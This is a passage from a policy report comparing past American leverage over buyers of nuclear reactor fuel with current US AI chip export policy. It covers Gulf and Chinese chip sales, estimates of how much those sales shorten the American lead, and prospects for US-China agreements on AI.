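| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the programme | 14.8 percent | 51.5 percent |
| Years of weapons work in which the US imposed sanctions | 29 percent | 8.9 percent |

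Countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a weapons programme easier and could explain why the first row seems to support Fuhrmann. After Miller accounted for this, having a reactor raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by only 40 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. When he counted only working reactors, countries with them started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without them.

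These results depend on very few cases. Miller's percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor working or under construction. One of the four is Iran, which began weapons work after its reactor project had stopped. Removing Iran noticeably weakens the effect in Miller's simplest model. So the study is good evidence that power reactors don't have a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

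The last two rows of the table fit Miller's explanation that an energy programme gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch and foreign governments something to cut off. Better information does not fully explain the intelligence result, though, because assessments of countries with energy programmes were more often too high. American analysts may just have been more suspicious of these countries.

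The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann's data include small research projects and training, which teach useful skills without making a country's electricity depend on the supplier. Power reactors teach similar skills but also create that dependence. India's first bomb fits this explanation, since the research reactor behind it ran on natural uranium and supplied no electricity. The studies do disagree about nuclear power agreements, which Fuhrmann also found to raise the risk of proliferation. Part of that link may exist because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to ask for civilian help. In South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, weapons work began before the first power reactor.

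Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* used the same agreements to study why countries offer civilian nuclear help. It found that they did so mainly for political reasons, such as strengthening friendly governments, and found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided them.

### When the threat worked

The threat to stop supply worked best when the buyer expected to need a lot of nuclear electricity. Taiwan planned to get half of its power from reactors that used American fuel, while the Tarapur reactors produced a very small share of India's. The threat also worked better when the buyer had less to give up. South Korea only had to cancel a reprocessing plant it had not yet received, but India had already tested a device and could separate plutonium itself.

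A supplier's influence also depended on other suppliers refusing to sell. The United States required safeguards on all of a buyer's sites from 1978, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt that rule until 1992. France could therefore replace the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier without breaking the group's guidelines. But in the Korean case, Canada supported the American demand and France did not insist on its contract.

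The supplier must also care more about nonproliferation than about whatever else it wants from the buyer. Miller notes that the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests took priority. It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

In the clearest successes, the buyer depended on the United States for more than fuel. Miller himself calls Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan easy cases, because all four were American allies or friends. His earlier doctoral research, described in Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, found that countries more dependent on the United States in general were more likely to refrain from a weapons programme. Threatening to stop fuel probably added to the pressure, but there is no good example of such a threat changing a hostile state's policy on its own.

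### Russia's position today

Russia now has much of the position that the United States lost. In mid-2024, it was building about 20 reactors in other countries, far more than any other exporter, and it has around 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. Its state company, Rosatom, often arranges the finance and prefers to sell fuel for the reactor's whole life. Since Soviet times, Russia has also had a policy of taking back spent fuel from reactors it supplies. Miller sees this as good for nonproliferation, because the buyer has less reason to enrich or reprocess.

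But Russia can use the same dependence for other purposes. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned most Russian oil and coal but not nuclear fuel. Five EU members had Russian-designed reactors, and Hungary, which was buying two more, threatened to veto any ban. Ukraine was able to stop buying Russian fuel in 2022 because it had spent many years preparing an alternative. It had tested Westinghouse fuel in one of its Russian-designed reactors in 2005.

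The United States is also trying to end its dependence on Russian enriched uranium. It banned imports in 2024, with exemptions until the start of 2028 for companies that cannot find another source. Russia responded by restricting sales to the United States. American producers are still short of enriched uranium, so the United States has less to offer foreign buyers than it had in the 1960s.

### The Saudi agreement

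The Trump administration is trying to win back some of this trade. A report to Congress described in the Associated Press' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* sets a goal of 20 nuclear deals worldwide and says American inaction has helped competitors. In July 2026, the United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls it the basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades.

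The agreement requires less of the buyer than earlier ones did. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of IAEA rules that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Inspectors will get extra access only at sites where the two countries work together. It also begins a two-year study of enrichment. If both governments approve, Saudi Arabia could get an American-built plant that enriches uranium to 5 percent, or to as much as 20 percent after a second study. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

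Supporters of the 30-year U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement argue that without it, Russia or China would sell to Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Washington think tank AGSI, predicts that the agreement will give the United States more influence over the Saudi programme. According to press reports, an American company might run the enrichment plant as a "black box", without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges.

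Critics doubt that Russia or China would sell Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, since neither has offered it and Rosatom would rather sell the fuel. They also doubt that American companies will get much business. Saudi Arabia has already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) predicts that American reactors will cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones.

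Miller's research partly supports each side. He thinks the United States should sell more reactors and stop demanding the gold standard, because buyers can go to Russia instead. But he wants it to use quieter means, such as diplomacy and the threat of sanctions, to keep opposing the spread of enrichment. The fuel trade gave suppliers influence because most buyers could not make their own fuel. A Saudi enrichment plant would weaken that influence unless the United States could keep control of it. Saudi Arabia could try to seize the plant if relations broke down.

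The Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the agreement in early December 2026. One sponsor of the resolution called the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race", but *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could obstruct it. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text of the agreement contains no such condition.

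## Does selling American AI abroad protect the lead or reduce it?

The United States offers AI chips, cloud services and models to countries that are not rivals, hoping for the kind of influence it once had over buyers of reactor fuel. It has also licensed older chips for China, partly so that Chinese developers keep depending on American technology. Sales to non-rivals reduce the American lead very little as long as Chinese companies cannot use the chips. Sales to China could have shortened it by several months if BIS had approved everything exporters asked for. But Beijing let in few of the chips, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November 2026.

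### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. It promotes the "American AI stack", meaning chips, cloud services, models and software sold abroad as a package. In its AI Action Plan, the White House argued that the package would keep other countries from adopting a rival's technology. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a critical commentary, quotes the officials behind this policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, equated winning the AI race with market share. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, pointed to Chinese exports of Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. He warned that unless American products were as easy to buy, the United States would "forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

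Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, compared selling AI abroad to 5G, where Huawei won customers because America had no package to offer. AI Frontiers objects that 5G equipment works only with its maker's software, whereas a GPU can run anyone's model. A country could fill a data centre with Nvidia chips and run Alibaba's Qwen on them.

Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's order, accepts this objection. He has written that the United States might even subsidise data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers build and run the service together with chip suppliers and data-centre operators, as OpenAI has begun to do under the name "OpenAI for Countries". But in December 2025, most of the announced deals were for hardware alone.

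The programme has moved slowly. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the main gateway for these exports ("SI" stands for super intelligence). In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages, each from a group of companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups get priority when officials review their exports. Other federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). Companies could not apply for help with a particular sale until 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社. That was 16 months after Trump's order, so it is too early to say whether the programme wins any customers.

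Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026) that the programme could become a way of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Such deals might still be good business, but the programme would have given the United States no extra influence.

### The Gulf deals

Sales to the Gulf states have gone further. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. A year later, a much larger deal with Qatar set a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-run data centres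 in Qatar.

The deal sets conditions on physical security, remote access and customer screening, and BIS will monitor Qatar's compliance. In this respect it resembles a nuclear cooperation agreement, in which the buyer accepts inspections and limits on use. But the announced terms do not require Qatar to use American models.

The deal would directly reduce the American lead by a tiny amount. American companies will control two-thirds of the chips. If QAI's share consists of chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300, it equals about 1.5 percent of what the Institute for Progress expects American companies to produce in 2026 alone. If every chip in that share would otherwise have gone to an American developer, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a reduction of about two days in the lag between American and Chinese models.

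The larger risk is that a buyer rents its chips to Chinese developers. According to AI Frontiers, ByteDance and Alibaba were already using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A country that buys more chips than it can use at home has a strong incentive to rent the rest to companies like these, so the conditions on remote access matter more than the number of chips.

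### The case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that losing Chinese customers leaves American chipmakers with less to spend on the next generation of chips, because they fund research from sales.

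Software is another reason. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's software platform. To switch to Huawei, they have to rewrite and retune some of that code and put up with less mature tools. Developers have little reason to do this if they can buy Nvidia chips, but they must learn Huawei's system if they can't.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that a shortage of American chips helps Huawei. It adds that Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and that future AI services will probably run partly on such devices and partly in data centres. If Huawei's data-centre chips become nearly as good as America's, customers who already own its devices may prefer to buy everything from Huawei. The article therefore recommends selling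 China highly capable chips, but not the best ones. Sacks similarly said in July 2025 that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market.

Supporters and opponents of these sales are partly defending different leads. Huang and Brookings want to keep American chips ahead of Huawei's in the world market, while Sullivan and McGuire want to keep American models ahead of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. Selling an H200 to Moonshot helps Nvidia compete with Huawei and Moonshot compete with OpenAI, so it can protect the first lead and reduce the second.

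### How many H200s reached China?

The best figures on licences come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, exporters asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved just over 879,000. Both totals combine Nvidia and AMD chips.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. BIS approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD, a total of 272,000. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 chips from AMD through subsidiaries. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China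 In Six Months* (2026).

BIS's tables, dated 11 May, list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). That was 13 percent of what each could buy from Nvidia.

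Sales then picked up. In August, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). All were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, the range Allen gives, that would be 40,000 to 96,000 chips. The true number is probably closer to 96,000, because Hopper chips are no longer Nvidia's best and so probably sell at the lower end of that price range.

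| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters apply | 3.4 million from Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approves | 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| First large deliveries | About 20,000 H200s | By mid-August 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales for the quarter | Perhaps 40,000 to 96,000 Hopper chips | To 25 October 2026 |
| Further shipments planned | None | Announced 17 November 2026 |

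The $2.4 billion may include the chips that ByteDance and Tencent received in August, so adding the last two quantities could count those chips twice. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent. The halt came days after Huang resigned and in the same week as the new American rule on foreign data centres.

### Beijing's response

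For most of this period, the Chinese government was the main obstacle, because it blocked H200 imports until August and then licensed them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A company could therefore own tens of thousands of H200s but be unable to run most of them.

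Beijing's response gives some support to both sides of the American argument. If imports posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have little reason to limit them, so Brookings is probably right that American chips can take customers from Chinese chipmakers. But Washington cannot make Beijing accept enough of those chips to hurt Huawei. Sacks himself suggested in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

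Beijing can let in enough chips to relieve Chinese developers' worst shortages and still reserve most of the market for Huawei. If it does, the United States gives up some of its lead in models without slowing Chinese chipmaking much. Huawei's rapid growth in the first half of 2026 is only weak evidence of this, because hardly any H200s had arrived by then.

### What would the sales have cost?

The lag formula can be used to estimate roughly how much these sales could have reduced the American lead. The smuggling estimates that Feith cites imply that China had compute equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more and faster memory. The table counts every chip as one H100 and assumes that Chinese developers would divide the new compute between training and other work as they do now.

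| Chips added | Rise in China's compute | Lag lost at 12-fold yearly growth | Lag lost at 50-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 (highest estimate for Nvidia's quarter) | 5 percent | 1 week | 4 days |
| 879,000 (approved) | 44 percent | 1.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 170 percent | 4.8 months | 3 months |

The chips Nvidia actually sold to China had almost no effect on the American lead. Delivering everything that BIS approved would have shortened it by one or two months, and delivering everything that exporters requested, by three to five. The lead is four to eight months, so delivering all the requested chips could have removed more than half of it. China's own production has added to its compute since 2025, so the true reductions would be somewhat smaller.

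Critics add that chips are scarce, so a sale to China can leave an American developer with fewer. This reduces the American lead only slightly more, because American developers have about five times China's compute. If each of the 879,000 chips had come out of their supply, China's lag would have shrunk by 2.2 months instead of 1.8, so most of the reduction comes from the compute China gains. The condition that sales to China must not delay American orders is hard to verify when the same factories can make chips for both.

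Scarcity is a bigger problem for the argument about research money. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else, and it raises Nvidia's revenue only if the Chinese buyer pays more. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, about double that of a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of the total.

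Selling all 3.4 million chips at $25,000 each would have brought Nvidia and AMD $85 billion, before the US government took its 25% share. If the companies had chips to spare, that revenue could pay for a great deal of research. But the sales that would raise the most money would also close the gap fastest.

### Does dependence on chips carry over to models?

Chinese developers have competed with American developers despite relying on American hardware. AI Frontiers reports that they trained 100 of 103 recent models on it, which Huang could cite as proof that they still depend on Nvidia. In September 2025, Qwen nevertheless overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open-weight models, and many Western companies now run Chinese models on American chips.

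Selling more chips abroad may favour Chinese models. Companies and governments that own chips often want an open-weight model, which they can run privately and modify, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The makers of closed American models gain little from a chip sale unless the buyer also agrees to use their services.

The argument about Huawei's customers also has a gap. Huawei was expected to make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, well below Chinese demand, and it exported none. While a company can sell every chip it makes, competing imports do not reduce how many it sells. Imports could still lower Huawei's prices or give developers less reason to learn its software. Those effects would grow if Huawei made enough chips to need more customers.

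AI Frontiers also cited analysts who expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because it could not import enough fast memory, but its shipments rose. Huawei does not plan to have a chip as fast as the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, so the United States could wait at least another year before a chip like the H200 faced an equal Chinese competitor. If there is a good time to sell to China, it is probably when Huawei can offer its customers something nearly as good, because refusing then would deny China less and cost Nvidia more.

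### Chips are a poor substitute for fuel

Reactor fuel gave suppliers influence because customers had to keep buying more. The table compares it with the main things American AI companies sell.

| What the supplier provides | If the supplier stops | Can the buyer stockpile it? | Can the supplier see how the buyer uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | The reactor stops, often after one to three years | Yes, cheaply | Yes, through inspections |
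| Chips | They keep working, but no newer ones arrive | Yes, at great cost | Rarely, unless the buyer accepts checks |
| Software and servicing | Most systems keep working, with more faults over time | Partly | Partly |
| Cloud access | The buyer loses it at once | No | Yes, to a large extent |

Suppose a country buys 20,000 chips a year, each of which lasts five years, and the supplier cuts it off once it has 100,000. It then loses 20,000 chips a year and still has some working in the fifth year. A government that wants its own chatbot or hospital software could manage quite well for most of that time, but a rival trying to keep up with the frontier would suffer sooner. If Nvidia's chips kept improving at their recent pace, a new chip at the end of the five years would be about 11 times as fast as the last ones the country bought.

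A cloud provider can end access almost at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026. For this reason, AI Frontiers favours renting chips over selling them, following a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. The provider can check who its customers are, stop suspiciously large training runs and offer a model without handing over its parameters. It also earns a steady income instead of a single payment. But a developer who has trained a model on rented chips keeps the model when the rental ends, so the supplier can cut off only future computing.

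Software and servicing fall in between. If Nvidia stopped updating a buyer's software, the installed version would still run, but the buyer would have to fix faults and adapt it to new models without Nvidia's help. ByteDance, which employs thousands of engineers, could manage this work, though a small customer would find it a nuisance.

Selling chips to China differs from selling reactor fuel in a more basic way. Suppliers could sell reactor fuel freely while withholding the enrichment plant needed to turn it into bomb material, but an H200 itself provides the compute that the controls are meant to limit. Access to a hosted model is closer to reactor fuel, because the customer gets the benefit of the technology without the means to reproduce it. Distillation weakens that distinction, because a customer can use the hosted model's outputs to train its own model.

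### Making a threat the buyer believes

A buyer's dependence gives the supplier influence only if the buyer thinks that breaking the terms will hurt it, as Taiwan's officials did in 1977. The supplier must also be willing to lose the sale, and the buyer must believe that the supply will continue if it keeps its promises.

That last condition limits how often a supplier can use the threat. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $20 billion and maintaining its own supplier would cost an extra $2 billion a year. Maintaining its own supplier is then worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 percent a year. If the United States cuts off only buyers that break their promises, a buyer that plans to keep its promises will put the chance near zero. If cut-offs seem unrelated to buyers' behavior, even a loyal customer has reason to look elsewhere. Iran and Brazil both used unreliable foreign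 supply to justify enriching uranium at home.

Buyers have several reasons to worry about relying on American supply. The US government reversed itself on the H20 within months, and its order on Mythos and Fable covered allies who had done nothing wrong. Nvidia's halt in November left Chinese companies with licences for chips they could no longer buy from it. Stan describes a €30 billion European plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres, as Europe's answer to this uncertainty, though most of the money is still missing. These data centres would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but would still need chips, the best of which are American.

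The November rule applies the threat more precisely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Such a country could face restrictions on its exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the American control system. BIS can't switch off the chips a data centre already has, so its influence over the operator depends on how much the operator wants to buy more.

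The rule also shows that a threat can affect customers who have kept their promises. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need licences for advanced chips, and many of them have no Chinese clients. If BIS approves their applications quickly, they may accept the licence requirement in exchange for a reliable supply. Long delays would give them a reason to try Huawei once it has chips to export.

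### Which buyers resemble fuel customers?

Qatar is fairly similar to the countries that used to buy American nuclear fuel. It has money and wants AI, but it has no chip industry and will need newer chips after 2028. In return for chips, the United States has asked for security and control over who uses them. American influence is strongest over the 200,000 chips in American-run data centres, where the operator can refuse a customer immediately, and weaker over the 100,000 that QAI will own. This influence also depends on China having few chips to export. If Huawei could offer Qatar a similar deal without conditions, an American threat to cut off supply would be much less effective, as happened when France agreed to supply fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur.

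Large allies fit the model less well. European countries depend on American chips, but the United States has fewer security concerns about how they use them, so it gains little from threatening to cut off supply. It has more to lose if these countries start to doubt its reliability. The advantage of selling to them is mostly commercial, and hosted services would help American model developers more than hardware alone.

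China fits worst because it has its own chipmaker and a government that rations American imports, and it can answer a cut-off by restricting minerals that American industry needs. The H200 licences also set few conditions worth enforcing. They required buyers to screen remote users, but did not require China to limit dangerous models or accept inspections of its data centres. Selling chips to China may still make sense as trade, or as a concession in a wider negotiation. But if the United States wants to be able to withdraw the compute later, renting would give it more control than selling. Yet the January rule made it possible to sell H200s in China, while the November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent abroad.

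## Can a country hold back a rival and still make agreements with it?

A country can hold back a rival and still make agreements with it, but mainly on matters that don't change their relative strength. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT while the West was embargoing technology exports to the Soviet Union, because both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. In November 2026, the United States and China reached an understanding on military AI three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. But the United States and China have not agreed to keep dangerous models from anyone else, and a policy of keeping China behind gives it little reason to help do so.

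### Who gained from the NPT?

In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) describes the NPT as both a grand bargain and a conspiracy. In the bargain, most states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The conspiracy was between the two superpowers, which kept their own arsenals and denied the bomb to others, especially their own allies.

States without the bomb also gained from each other's promises. Suppose two neighbours both prefer that neither has nuclear weapons, but each would build them if it expected the other to. If both accept inspections, they can avoid an arms race. A fixed threshold allows this because every country can stay below it at the same time.

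Two rivals cannot both be ahead, however, so if China's lag falls from six months to four, the American lead falls by the same two months. China also cannot end the controls by making a promise. A state that accepts nuclear safeguards can usually buy reactor fuel, but under the present rules no commitment on AI safety would get a Chinese company Nvidia's best chips.

### How the superpowers agreed

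West Germany was the main obstacle to the NPT. In the early 1960s, the United States was promoting the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union had fought Germany in the Second World War and feared any plan that brought West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. In February 1964, the Soviet ambassador told Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, that his government was worried about nuclear weapons spreading to Germany. Rusk said that the United States was mainly worried about China.

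In October 1964, the Soviet leaders who had just removed Nikita Khrushchev took a harder line, calling a NATO nuclear force incompatible with a nonproliferation treaty. That same month, China tested its first bomb. President Johnson set up a committee to review US policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, and in January 1965 it concluded unanimously that the United States should try to prevent further spread.

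By late 1966, the United States had given up the fleet, and the Soviet Union had accepted the American nuclear weapons already in allied countries, as long as they stayed in American custody. Negotiators put this understanding into a draft of Article I, which hardly changed before countries signed the treaty in 1968.

McDonnell gives three reasons for the success. The deal gave neither superpower an advantage over the other, both were thinking years ahead, and neither could easily cheat in secret. NATO, for example, could not have hidden a multinational fleet.

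An earlier agreement met fewer of these conditions. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed a pause in nuclear testing during talks on a permanent ban. McDonnell finds the offer puzzling because the United States had better warheads, and a ban would have preserved its lead. The pause lasted nearly three years. But new American data suggested that tests were easier to hide than experts had thought. The United States then wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A country that is behind may therefore accept a deal that keeps it behind, but its rival will want strong proof that it is complying.

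The Western embargo on the Soviet Union continued throughout the NPT talks, so it did not rule out cooperation. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and it did not need Western computers to benefit from a treaty that kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

China was one of the countries that worried the superpowers. The NPT offered it favourable terms by recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state, but China did not join until 1992. The treaty could take effect without China, but a capable state outside it could still help others build nuclear weapons, as China helped Pakistan before joining.

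### Did the chip controls cost the United States a partner?

On the 2026 CFR podcast, Sebastian Mallaby argued that Biden's officials had to choose in 2022 between keeping powerful AI from China and keeping it from terrorists and rogue states. He said that by denying China chips, they lost its possible help with the second. He thought they could have told Beijing that both countries would have the technology and should jointly control its spread.

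Mallaby worried most about open-weight models. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer cannot switch it off. By contrast, he said, Anthropic and OpenAI were able to cut off access when hackers used their models in an attack in Mexico. He thought an American ban on powerful open-weight models would be pointless if Chinese companies kept publishing them. But if both countries agreed, they could offer AI to everyone else on condition that nobody released it in a dangerous form. Other countries would have little choice but to accept, because most depend on American chips.

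Chris McGuire replied that the Biden White House had considered joint management and rejected it. Officials thought it would be "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, which they believed they could get. They also did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. According to McGuire, Beijing sees arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He said there was "no chance" of a joint approach.

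McGuire did think narrower cooperation was possible under the controls. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with the Russians on permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Both sides wanted to keep thieves and rogue officers from using their weapons. He thought AI models that make biological weapons easy to build were a similar case, because no government wants such models to spread.

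Neither man can show what China would have done in 2022. Mallaby based his view partly on a recent trip to China, where he found academics and company leaders seriously debating how to keep AI under human control, but that does not show what their government would have signed. McGuire knew more about official relations, but by his account the administration decided not to make the offer, so nobody learned whether China would have refused.

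McGuire also argued that slowing China would slow the spread of open-weight models, since the best ones are Chinese. So far the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing strong models, including Kimi K3 in July 2026. The controls may encourage publication, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let them run the model on their own chips.

A ban on all powerful open-weight models would be hard to agree on, because China would give up much more than the United States, whose best models are closed. Both countries would give up less under a ban limited to models that could help a novice make a pathogen. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, because a developer cannot publish a model in secret. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, has written that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological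 capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and a shared interest of this kind led to the NPT.

### Belfield's treaty for advanced chips

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT's safeguards rule, would turn chip controls into a bargain: countries could buy large quantities of the best chips only if they met standards for the safe development of frontier models. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether countries met them.

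The system would start with a registry that gave each advanced chip an identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough at first. Random audits would follow, and chips made later could have built-in features that verify their location or limit how many can work together. Only a few governments would need to take an active part, because the companies that make advanced chips and the tools to make them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

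Belfield expects China to start outside the agency because of general hostility, its objections to the existing controls and Western fears of espionage. He admits that the treaty could increase tension with China and encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might also resent another division between states that are allowed to have a technology and those that are not. But he argues that China would at least have a way to regain access to chips, by proving that it met the standards.

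That promise conflicts with the aim of preserving a lead. If China passed its inspections and then bought enough chips to double its compute, its lag would shrink by more than three months under the earlier formula, assuming 12-fold yearly growth. A president who wanted the largest possible lead would be tempted to refuse the sale, and Beijing would expect that. To make the offer credible, Washington would have to accept a smaller lead in return for inspections, perhaps by agreeing in advance how many chips China could buy.

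China would also need to join the treaty once Huawei had enough chips to export. Otherwise, countries that failed their inspections could buy from Huawei.

### Would a bid for dominance invite sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China can safely try to dominate the other with AI. They favour deterrence between rivals and denying AI to terrorists.

Suppose the United States built a data centre in the desert to develop superintelligence. China would have a reason to stop the project, because it might be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and would be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system. It might begin by spying and secretly sabotaging training runs, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses, and finally use missiles. Building the data centre underground would add years and could raise the cost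 to several hundred billion dollars. If each side expects the other to wreck such a project, neither should attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation.

They want both powers to guard against terrorists by keeping track of advanced chips, protecting the parameters of dangerous models and agreeing not to publish models with the skills of expert virologists. Their precedent is the American programme that helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States paid to protect a former enemy's materials because it did not want anyone else to get them.

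Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, China might tolerate a six-month American lead but attack if it expected to fall permanently behind. Export controls that worked extremely well could therefore make the United States less safe. McGuire, by contrast, thinks that a larger lead is always better.

The main objection is that a rival may not know when to attack. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a project to automate AI research can look like an ordinary company's work on its next product. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. Chinese intelligence would probably know less, so China could miss a dangerous project or start a conflict over a harmless one.

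Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem. They want rivals to understand in advance what response each action would bring, and they suggest inspections by AI systems that could report whether a project follows the rules without revealing its secrets. These measures would help, but they would require much of the trust and negotiation that deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary. Deterrence may also be less stable here than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a country trying to stop an AI project would have to strike first, and its rival might strike back.

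### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after the first chip rules. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

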